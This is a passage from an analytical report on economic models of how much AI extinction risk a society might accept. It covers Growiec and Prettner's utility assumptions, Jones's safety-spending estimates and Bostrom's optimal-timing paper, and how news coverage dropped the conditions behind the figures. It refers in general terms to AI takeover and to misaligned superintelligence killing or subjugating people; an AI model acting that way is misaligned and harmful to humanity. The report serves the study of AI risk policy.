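where θ is the number that Jones calls γ. Death has a utility of zero, and so does life at bare subsistence.

In the current version of the paper, from April 2026, the baseline is γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Consumption grows by 30 percent a year after a takeover and by 1.75 percent without one. Growiec and Prettner report four limits for this case:

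- If the whole danger comes at the moment of takeover, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28 percent.
- If the danger at takeover is only 0.003 percent but an AI that cannot be corrected would kill everyone 50 years later, the chance of such an AI must be below 1.2 percent.
- If extinction is certain, it must come no sooner than 196 years after the takeover.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never accepts the AI.

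The first three limits are nearly the same result. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the years after year 196 contain 0.28 percent of all the wellbeing the planner counts. Losing those years for certain is therefore as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. The years after year 50 contain about 22 percent, so the planner can accept a risk of disaster in year 50 that is more than four times as high as the acceptable risk of an immediate one.

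Discounting makes the planner less cautious than the first limit suggests. A planner who would refuse a 0.3 percent risk of human extinction today would accept certain extinction in 200 years, because a 3 percent discount rate puts almost no weight on people alive then.

The fourth limit, "never", is a slight exaggeration. In the first version of the paper, the yearly risk rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. With discounting, a planner would accept even that rising risk if it began low enough. The paper's formula puts that starting level at about 1 in 23,000 a year, and the risk would double over the first 36 years. For a risk that rises and then levels off, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's own tables accepts up to about 1 in 11,000 a year. "Never" is correct for any risk much larger than these.

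The 0.28 percent figure is a risk cutoff, in the same sense as Jones's 35 percent. Growiec and Prettner call it a limit on p(doom), but they calculate it for p₃, the risk of extinction once a takeover has happened. In one of their illustrations, a takeover has a 2 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 19 percent chance of ending in extinction. Total p(doom) is then 0.38 percent, which matches a forecast by a group of skilled forecasters. The figure to compare with the cutoff is the 19 percent, not the total, even though the total looks close to 0.28 percent.

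### Why the limit is so low

The limit depends far more on γ than on growth or discounting. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's results are:

| γ | Highest one-time risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 (log) | 45.4% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 379 years |

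With γ = 1.5, the limit on acceptable extinction risk is at most about 0.3 percent for every combination of growth rates between 5 and 40 percent and discount rates between 0.2 and 5 percent. Under log utility, it ranges from 5.5 to 91 percent across the same combinations.

Jones also found that the acceptable extinction risk falls as γ rises, but much more slowly. With γ = 2, his cutoff for 10 percent growth without medical gains is 4.9 percent, over 4,000 times the figure in the last row of the table. Growth rates cannot explain the gap, because Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth than Jones does, which should make their planner accept more risk.

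The two models differ in how good they assume life already is. Jones chose the constant in his utility function so that a year of life would be worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's function has no such constant, so the value of life depends on how far consumption is above subsistence. The results in their tables are consistent with a starting consumption of 47,000 times subsistence.

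With γ = 1.5, utility cannot exceed 2. A person at 47,000 times subsistence has a utility of 1.991, or 99.5 percent of the maximum. Unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent to that, so no planner using this function would accept an extinction risk above half a percent to get it. Ordinary growth would also close part of the gap without AI. Averaged over all future years, with discounting, utility would fall short of the maximum by 0.36 percent without AI and 0.08 percent with it, a difference of 0.28 percentage points.

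The function also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. The next table shows the value of a year of life for each γ and what happens if that value is set to 6, as in Jones, with everything else unchanged. Growiec and Prettner do not report the second or fourth columns, but both follow from their formulas.

| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 |
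|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 10.8 | 45.4% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

With Jones's value of life, the baseline limit is 16 percent rather than 0.28 percent. Jones's second model gives about 10 percent for the same γ, and nearly all of the gap between the two figures comes from the faster growth that Growiec and Prettner assume.

A value of 430 doesn't fit how people behave. At $40,000 of consumption a year, it implies that a year of life is worth $17 million, while the evidence Jones used suggests about $250,000. Someone with these preferences would give up a third of her consumption for the rest of her life to avoid a single 1 in 1,000 chance of dying today, compared with 0.6 percent under Jones's value and the same γ.

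The starting figure of 47,000 looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, the limit would be about 9 percent. Growiec and Prettner explain that consumption has to be measured against subsistence so that the choice of units does not affect the result, which makes a figure as large as 47,000 surprising.

Growiec and Prettner could also defend a low limit by arguing that the evidence on the value of life comes from small risks to individuals, while extinction also destroys everything that would have come after. They cite Robson and Samuelson (2010), who argued that evolution should make people dislike a risk to everyone more than the same risk to each person separately. But for a planner with Jones's value of life to stop at 0.28 percent, the additional loss from extinction would have to be about 66 times as large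 as the loss from the deaths themselves. Many people who care about future generations would accept that figure or a higher one. That is a moral claim, though, and Growiec and Prettner's planner reaches 0.28 percent without it.

Their limit also does not count the benefit of longer lives. If halving mortality lowered the planner's discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent, as it would in Jones's second model, the baseline limit would rise from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that lower mortality would strengthen the case for taking the gamble, but they reply that the risk from AI is far larger than the other extinction risks that AI might reduce. That is a good answer about asteroids and pandemics, but it does not address ordinary deaths from cancer or old age.

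The March 2025 version goes too far in saying that only unbounded utility, as in the log case, could overturn the cautious result. Utility is bounded when γ = 1.5, yet either an ordinary value of life or a large fall in mortality is then enough to raise the limit above 15 percent.

### From one in a hundred thousand to 0.28 percent

The first version of the paper, dated 11 March 2025, used γ = 2 as its baseline, with the same growth and discounting, and gave a limit of 0.00001, or one in a hundred thousand. It also put the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction at 379 years.

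By April 2026, Growiec and Prettner had changed the baseline to γ = 1.5, which made the limit about 240 times higher. The headline figure now comes from a different row of the table, not from new evidence about AI or a corrected calculation, and the results for γ = 2 are identical in the two versions. Growiec and Prettner first described γ = 2 as a "realistic" degree of risk aversion, and they later described γ = 1.5 the same way. To support 1.5, they cite Chetty (2006) and Guvenen (2006), which they had already cited in the first version for values of 1 and above.

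One passage in the later version misprints the limit as "about 0.0028%", apparently because someone put a percent sign after the probability 0.0028. The table and the discussion both give the correct figure of 0.28 percent. A journalist who relied on the misprinted passage would quote a limit a hundred times too low.

James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress, covered the first version the day after its date. He reported in *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025) that the acceptable risk of extinction would be "less than one in a hundred thousand" if people are as risk-averse as research suggests. This was accurate at the time, but the figure is now out of date, and readers can't tell that from the column.

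Pethokoukis kept the most important condition and put it in ordinary words, which few of those who repeated the one-in-three figure did. He also warned that the conclusions "depend entirely on assumptions about risk and future value that can't be proven" and that small changes would lead to different advice, as the paper's later revision confirmed.

Pethokoukis still omits the growth rate and the discount rate, and his phrase "as research suggests" makes γ = 2 sound settled. He also leaves out the log-utility result in the same table, where the planner accepts a 45 percent risk. He does mention people who are "considerably less concerned" about risk, but he reports only that they would give up over 90 percent of consumption to prevent extinction, not how large a risk they would accept.

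He concluded that some people who worry about AI want to end its development, and summarised their position as "Shut it down." Growiec and Prettner do write that a planner would probably avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe. But they call for much more investment in safety and alignment research before a takeover.

Pethokoukis's column alone is too little evidence to tell whether cautious figures were quoted more carefully than permissive ones. He was more careful than van Rijmenam, who dropped the utility assumption altogether, but less thorough than Houlden or Gilson. He also disagreed with the paper, which gave him a reason to point out its assumptions. The critics who spread Jones's figure in June 2026 disliked it too, but most of them did not examine how he had calculated it.

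The limit seems to have spread little beyond that column. Growiec lists his work and media appearances in *AI Doom*. The interviews and podcasts are almost entirely in Polish, and include one with the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza in March 2025 and one with the business site Money.pl that May. Their titles are either questions about whether AI will destroy humanity or warnings that it might. None mentions an acceptable level of risk, so the headlines, at least, present Growiec as forecasting danger.

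In a LessWrong post, Growiec wrote that journals had rejected the paper seven times without sending it to referees. When a journal did send it out, a referee complained that the probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that they have to be subjective, since nobody can study past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI, and that the central argument does not rely on any specific probability.

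He is right about the limits, which do not depend on a forecast. But the referee's objection would have been much stronger if it had been about the utility function, which can be checked against evidence. *Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026.

### What the planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to make AI safe. They use log utility for this, since a planner with a higher γ would either refuse the AI or pay almost everything. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover.

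This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption that grows by 30 percent a year recovers from an 87.5 percent cut in about seven years. The planner would therefore reach every future level of wealth about seven years later. Even with a 1 percent risk at takeover followed by a 1 percent chance of an AI that cannot be corrected, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption.

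Growiec and Prettner compare these sums with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". Their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. The comparison therefore shows that safety would be worth a great deal if money could buy it, but not how much to spend on safety research that might fail.

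### How much Jones would spend

Jones took up that second question in his 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value of a statistical life, as he did in *The A.I. Dilemma*. At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. US output is around $80,000 per person a year, so removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth more than a year of the country's output. Spread over ten years, that amount would justify spending 12.5 percent of output annually. The calculation counts only people alive today.

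Jones compares this with Covid-19. Pethokoukis reported his estimate that societies in effect gave up about 4 percent of their output to fight a disease with a fairly small risk of death. In the United States, that is about $3,200 per person. At $10 million per life, $3,200 is a fair price for lowering everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 3,000, and many forecasts of the risk from AI are hundreds of times larger.

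The comparison is useful because it starts from what governments did rather than from a utility function, but it is limited as evidence. Governments knew that closing schools and businesses would slow the virus, at least for a while, whereas nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. People also still disagree about whether the Covid measures were justified. If they were excessive, they are a poor guide to what society should spend on AI safety.

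In Jones's model, the planner therefore keeps increasing safety spending until the next dollar would reduce the risk of extinction too little to justify its cost. Spending an extra 1 percent of output for one year costs about $800 per person. By the same arithmetic as before, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.008 percentage points, or 1 in 12,500.

Jones does not know how dangerous AI is or how well safety spending works, so he solved the model for many combinations of assumptions. Pethokoukis gives the best amount to spend on safety as around 16 percent of output in one case and about 8 percent on average. In some combinations the best amount is zero, which can happen when the risk is very small or when money can hardly reduce it. For example, removing a total risk of 1 in 20,000 is not worth even 1 percent of a year's output.

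The 8 percent average combines cases where society should spend nothing with others where it should spend far more, so it does not show that 8 percent is likely to be the right amount. It does support spending much more than the world does now, because spending too little would do great harm in the cases where AI is dangerous and safety work succeeds. Which case applies depends mostly on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and valuing lives more precisely would not answer that.

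### The same planner gambles and pays

An economist can accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in one paper and recommend spending 8 percent of output to avoid extinction in another without having changed his mind, because both results can come from the same planner with the same value of life.

In Jones's first model, the log-utility planner accepts a 33 percent risk, and survivors consume 55 times as much as people do today. Their utility is 10, so the gamble is worth 0.67 × 10, or 6.7. Suppose that someone offers to lower the risk from 33 to 32 percent in return for a share of survivors' consumption every year. The planner should accept as long as

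0.68 × (10 + log(1 − share)) ≥ 6.7,

which allows a share of up to 13.7 percent. So the planner who looks reckless would give up nearly 14 percent of consumption, about $300,000 a year for each survivor, to remove one percentage point of risk. To remove all of it, the planner would give up 96 percent and live on twice today's consumption.

The planner accepts a 33 percent extinction risk only because the alternative is to go without AI's benefits. With the same preferences, a planner who could buy safety would spend heavily on it, because a survivor with 55 times today's consumption has a great deal to lose and gets little from the last few percent of her income. A writer who quotes the one-in-three figure without saying that the planner cannot buy safety leaves out this part of the result.

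Jones usually presented both the risk society might accept and the case for spending on safety. His August 2025 slides on safety spending include the 33 percent figure, and in San Francisco he described the one-in-three gamble and then proposed taxing AI chips. Most others reported only one of the two. Pethokoukis described the spending paper in some detail, including the chip tax, but did not mention the one-in-three result. He also wrote that Jones's research supports spending at least 1 percent of output, without mentioning the cases where the best amount is zero. SIEPR's headline about the New York Times coverage was a question about how much society should spend to avoid an AI apocalypse, and gave no figure.

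Gilson's article came out before the spending paper, so he could not have included it. Those who wrote about Jones in June 2026 quoted only his sentence from 2023, although the spending paper had been public for more than a year and was directly relevant to what an economist might do at an AI company.

That coverage presented Jones as an economist who finds a one-in-three chance of extinction acceptable. Growiec had read the same work as a warning, though the planner in his own model would refuse a risk a hundred times smaller. In his LessWrong post, he was glad that Jones had used his reputation "to warn the economists of AI existential risk" in a leading journal.

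## Bostrom's 2026 paper on accepting risk for longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer lives as almost the whole benefit of AI, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planner gains nothing from them. Bostrom compares how long people alive today could expect to live with and without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His paper is not a growth model and has no consumption or growth rate.

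Bostrom warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the new paper, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation may kill her, but she will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom does not consider a world without superintelligence safe.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, which is world life expectancy at birth minus the median age, rounded. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens expected life when

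(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

If AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and a 10 percent chance of letting people live another 1,400 years, they can expect 140 more years on average. That is three and a half times the 40 years they can expect without AI. At a risk of 98 percent, the average falls to 28 years, so refusing AI is better.

The 97 percent is what this report calls a risk cutoff. If life after AI were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6 percent. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33.3 percent (1 − 40/60). This figure is unrelated to Jones's one in three.

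The cutoff stays high even if superintelligence is unlikely to end ageing. If a safe superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise changed nothing, survivors could expect to live 176 more years on average, and by Bostrom's method the cutoff would still be 77 percent.

In both Jones's mortality result and Bostrom's paper, the cutoff is one minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to its value with AI. Bostrom's formula gives Jones's 50 percent if life expectancy doubles, but his own figure is higher because he multiplies life expectancy by 35. Jones's planner also values consumption and, in the main version, counts the extra people born into a longer-lived population, while Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom summarises Jones's paper accurately in a footnote but repeats none of its numbers.

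### When later years count for less

Bostrom gets the 97 percent by giving a year of life twelve centuries from now the same weight as next year. He also tries discount rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent. With a constant risk of death, the discounted value of a life is 1 divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. At a 3 percent discount rate, life without AI is worth 1/0.055, or 18 years, and life with it is worth 1/0.0307, or 33 years, so the cutoff falls to 44 percent. Bostrom does not print that number, but it follows from his formulas and fits his table, where a planner who cannot make AI safer launches at a 20 percent risk and never launches at 50 percent.

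Bostrom then lets each additional year of life add less value than the one before, using the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family of functions that Jones applies to consumption. Because γ here applies to years of life, Bostrom's main value of 0.26, taken from health economics, is not comparable with Jones's 1 or 2. γ also measures risk aversion, because someone who gains little from later years is less willing to risk earlier years to get them.

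Without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 93 percent. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept a 40 percent risk of death to double their remaining life, which still seems far more than most people would take. With a γ of 0.8, the cutoff would be 13 percent for a doubling and 51 percent for Bostrom's 1,400 years. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture", but he tested only values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35.

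### Waiting for a safer AI

The option to wait lowers the acceptable risk much more. Suppose that launching AI today carries a 50 percent risk, and that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. After a year, the risk is 45 percent and about 2.5 percent of people have died, so a person's chance of reaching the long life has risen from 50 to nearly 54 percent. Bostrom's planner keeps waiting until another year would lose more lives than it saves. Without discounting, the planner waits 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent and a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

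The next table gives the highest risk at which the planner would launch. Most entries follow from Bostrom's formulas. The two waiting figures in the last row are for starting risks of 20 percent or more and come from the tables in the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumptions | Launch now or never | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
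| All years count equally | 97% | 19% | 3.4% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 3% discount rate, life after AI twice as good | 72% | 25% | 5.3% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 61% | 18–22% | about 4% |

The 97 percent figure applies only to a society that must choose between launching immediately and never launching. If research could halve the risk every year, the same planner, with the same hope of 1,400 years of life, would wait about seven months rather than launch immediately at a 5 percent risk.

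Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk would be 20 percent today. A planner pauses for about nine months once AGI exists and, by his numbers, launches at a risk of roughly 9 percent. In another version, the planner doesn't know the risk and runs safety tests before deciding. The risk might be anything from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. The average risk at launch is between 4 and 21 percent, depending on the scenario.

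Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half is literal, because when the planner can also shorten the five years, the best launch date in the 20 percent case is 1.3 years from now, with the whole wait spent on the pause.

### Who counts

Some living people gain more from an early launch than others. Bostrom's formula implies that, with a 3 percent discount rate and no option to wait, someone who expects to live another 10 years would accept a risk of up to 76 percent, and someone who expects another 60 years would accept up to 34 percent. He infers that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, and so should the poor, who have less to lose. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier.

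Bostrom's analysis gives no weight to people who have not been born. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, in which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists. Bostrom says the whole problem is too complex for one analysis, so he leaves the "impersonal" perspective, which includes future generations, for later work. In a note above the LessWrong copy, he adds that he had planned to cover both perspectives but the text was getting too long, and that the second part "might never get done". He also sets aside digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

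Leaving out future generations changes the advice about waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The difference can be large. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of ending humanity each year, and that a planner cares only about whether humanity survives to enjoy a safe superintelligence. If AI would carry a 20 percent risk today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, this planner waits 29 years, until the risk is below 1 percent. Bostrom's undiscounted planner, who counts only people now alive, waits eight months.

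### Objections and replies

Many of the objections appeared in the comments under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong. Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom had combined the person-affecting view with a very narrow account of what people want. He said that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but answered that concern for one's children favours a later launch while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he had put off.

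The first half of that answer is reasonable, but the second half is a large concession. Someone who badly wants humanity to continue would lose more from extinction than her own remaining years. Bostrom's formulas leave out that additional loss, even though she is one of the existing people he set out to count.

Bostrom also told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories hold seats. Another commenter objected that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they served living citizens than all possible future people. The commenter agreed that governments favour the living,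 but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom replied that his earlier papers had worked out the implications of the impersonal view, and that exploring one moral position at a time is normal in philosophy.

The same critic complained that Bostrom often leaves out the condition on his claims. In his conclusion, he writes that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. The criticism is fair, although his title refers to "existing people" and he names this stance in the second sentence of his abstract. He also sounds more confident in the copy of the paper on his own website, where he writes that it becomes "clear" that people would live longer on average if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon. The LessWrong copy has "plausible" instead, which is easier to defend.

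Bostrom treats failure as death, but some commenters thought that a badly aligned AI, or one that obeyed only a few powerful people, could do worse by keeping people alive in misery. If half of all failures left people with 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the basic cutoff would fall from 97 to 65 percent. In his conclusion, however, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, perhaps as high as 100 percent. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

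Others asked why Bostrom had not given a probability that ordinary medicine would defeat ageing without superintelligence. He had included a case in which mortality collapses before launch, which leads the planner to wait longer, but he didn't say how likely that is. If people had a 10 percent chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, the basic cutoff would be 87 percent, and with a 50 percent chance it would be 49 percent. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) would be a reason to wait longer. He added that medicine has progressed slowly so far and that very few people sign up for cryonics.

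In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but a planner who would bring the launch forward by almost four years is accelerating AI, even with a pause at the end.

### How the claim travelled

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper loosely, using it as a respectable calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that he was not particularly good at staying "on message".

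Early accounts of the paper varied. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reproduced the abstract, including the statement that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper a case for "cautious acceleration", which is close to Bostrom's slogan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter, used the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His summary was that superintelligence is worth pursuing even if there is a "non-zero chance" that it kills the species, a phrase that covers both a 97 percent chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

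More coverage followed Wired's interview with Bostrom that spring. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, cited Wired and said Bostrom thinks "a small chance" of extinction might be worth the benefits, but gave no figure. Small risks are acceptable in Bostrom's models, and they are the only acceptable ones if safety improves very quickly. But the summary doesn't mention waiting, and when waiting isn't an option, the highest acceptable risk in his models ranges from about 30 percent to more than 99 percent. A reader would probably picture a risk of 1 or 2 percent, and might assume that anyone who puts the danger at 25 percent must disagree with him, although by his simplest calculation that person should launch.

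Futurism ran the headline *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take*, which presents taking the risk as a duty, although Bostrom was comparing life expectancies. The article gives no threshold either, but it quotes Bostrom telling Wired that he was asking what would be best for "the currently existing human population".

The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported the number most exactly. Its article *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) ("Everyone dies anyway") said that developing superintelligence could be rational at a risk of up to 97 percent, depending on the parameters. It explained that this means accepting extinction in 96 cases out of 100, and that Bostrom considered only people alive now. A second article, *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026) ("Risk extinction to live 1,400 years?"), printed the inequality and showed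 where the 1,400 years come from.

A third article, *Quem quer IA mais rápida?* (2026), was less careful. Its headline translates as "Who wants faster AI? The old, the sick and the poor, says study". Bostrom worked out what would be in these people's interest without asking anyone what they want, and he warned in a footnote that their stated preferences might differ. With "people would accept", Gilson similarly presented a result from Jones's model as a claim about real people.

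Coverage of Bostrom partly softened his claim, because it often described his argument without giving his number. Exame printed the number and kept its main condition. Jones's figure of one in three was often quoted in June 2026 without the assumptions behind it.

By November, coverage said little about the risk. After Bostrom appeared on a podcast, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* led with the 1,400 years. It explained that the figure is a hypothetical average with no clinical evidence, and it discussed catastrophic risk in general terms, but it did not mention the 97 percent threshold. РБК-Україна's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років* ("People will be able to live up to 1,400 years"), which credits Business Insider, also omitted the threshold. Its headline presents an average that Bostrom had assumed as a predicted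 maximum.

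## Why the conditions drop out, and who is answerable

The retellings of Jones and Bostrom are too few to show why some writers keep a condition and others drop it. Psychologists at Cardiff University have studied a similar problem in health news by comparing hundreds of scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them.

### Caveats in health news

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported only that people who drink wine have more cancer, a headline that wine causes cancer was an exaggeration.

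| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration therefore appeared in press releases before it appeared in the news. Scientists usually help draft and approve press releases, so Sumner and colleagues held scientists mainly responsible. They also blamed competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. The study cannot prove that journalists copied the exaggerations, because something in a paper might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. But other research shows that journalists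 rely heavily on press releases.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same team, examined caveats and added press releases from leading journals. Only 14 percent of press releases about correlations included a caveat about cause and effect. When the press release had no caveat, 10 percent of the resulting news stories included one. When it did have one, the share rose to 46 percent, so more than half of those stories still left it out.

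These studies only observed what writers did. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. For randomly chosen releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. For the rest, they suggested a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

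The randomised comparison showed only small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording, and in 52 percent when they had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15 and 10 percent of stories respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason the effects were small is that the press offices had already become more careful, so many releases in the comparison groups were cautious too.

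Adams and colleagues then ignored the random assignment and compared press releases by what they contained. Even when a press release included a statement about cause and effect, only 20 percent of news stories did, compared with under 1 percent when the press release had none. This is again a correlation. Neither comparison gave any sign that careful press releases attract less coverage.

Writers may also leave caveats out for fear of boring people. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested whether caveats make stories less interesting in four experiments. In the first, people read short science stories online. Some stories ended by saying that more research was needed, and some also said why. The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points out of 100,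 and the caveat with a reason by about 19. Ratings of interest did not change. In the last experiment, 29 journalism students choosing stories in a mock newsroom picked press releases with caveats about as often as those without. Working editors might choose differently, though, and the experiments did not test whether readers remember a caveat or act on it.

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported fewer causal overstatements after the first Cardiff study came out. But *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, which covers releases up to 2026 on the brain disease chronic traumatic encephalopathy, found stronger causal language in 39 of 61 press releases than in the papers' abstracts. Random differences in wording alone would make the language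 stronger in about half the releases, so the averages are better evidence. The average score for causal language rose from 0.74 in the abstracts to 0.96 in the releases.

Journalists sometimes understate scientific findings. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used language models to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings. Journalists tended to play down findings from abstracts and overstate findings from the sections on limitations. Scientists may write more guardedly about limitations, which could produce the same pattern. Poynter, a journalism institute, described related research suggesting that journalists often soften exact numbers with words like "roughly". In Jones's case, the number was kept but its conditions were left out.

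Chatbot summaries may also leave out the conditions. Peters and Chin‐Yee (2025) tested ten language models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the 4,900 summaries were five times as likely as those by human experts to oversimplify the findings, and asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates may be out of date.

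### From medical findings to a theoretical model

In this research, the nearest match to leaving out "with log utility" is what *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) calls generalisation. A writer generalises by, for example, turning a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes into a claim about everyone with diabetes. Omitting "with log utility" can likewise turn a result about people with log utility into a claim about people in general.

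Caveats in medical reporting usually mean that readers should be less sure of a finding. Jones's arithmetic is certain given his assumptions, so adding "might" or "more research is needed" would not fix a sentence that leaves those assumptions out. Readers need to know which assumption to doubt. More data would not settle the matter the way a clinical trial can settle whether a drug works, because nobody can observe how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

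One of Bott's experiments helps to explain why "with log utility" did so little to caution lay readers in June 2026. Bott's team added meaningless caveats to stories. One story, about testosterone and empathy, ended with a "caveat" about activity in part of the brain, which did not limit the finding. Readers still rated the researchers about 6 points less confident. When the same fact followed "in an exciting development", the ratings did not fall. People can apparently take a warning from a caveat they do not understand, if it looks like a warning. "With log utility" does not look like one. Lay readers would at least have seen that there was a catch if the phrase had been "only if people have log utility".

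As far as the reports show, no press release prompted the June coverage, so the Cardiff findings have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to the Stanford article and the newsletter based on it.

News about Covid models is a closer comparison than news about drugs. *Welcome to the era of vague news* found that the media sometimes discussed the errors in pandemic forecasts, and sometimes explained that forecasts differed because modellers had made different assumptions. So reporters can explain a model's assumptions to the public. But they had unusual reasons to do so during the pandemic, because rival forecasts of the same death toll appeared side by side and readers wanted to know which to believe, whereas nobody printed Jones's 33 percent next to Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent.

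### Can an exact quotation mislead?

Some economists would object to the one-in-three figure even with every condition attached. Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known argument of this kind about climate change, in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). The paper criticises integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Governments use them to estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide. In 2010, a US government working group ran three such models and estimated that damage at about $5, $21 or $35, depending on whether it discounted the future at 5, 3 or 2.5 percent a year.

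Pindyck objected that modellers can choose inputs like the discount rate more or less as they please, even though the results depend heavily on them. He thought the equations for economic damage had no real basis in theory or data, and that the models were almost useless for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, such calculations can mislead policymakers by looking precise and scientific when they are not.

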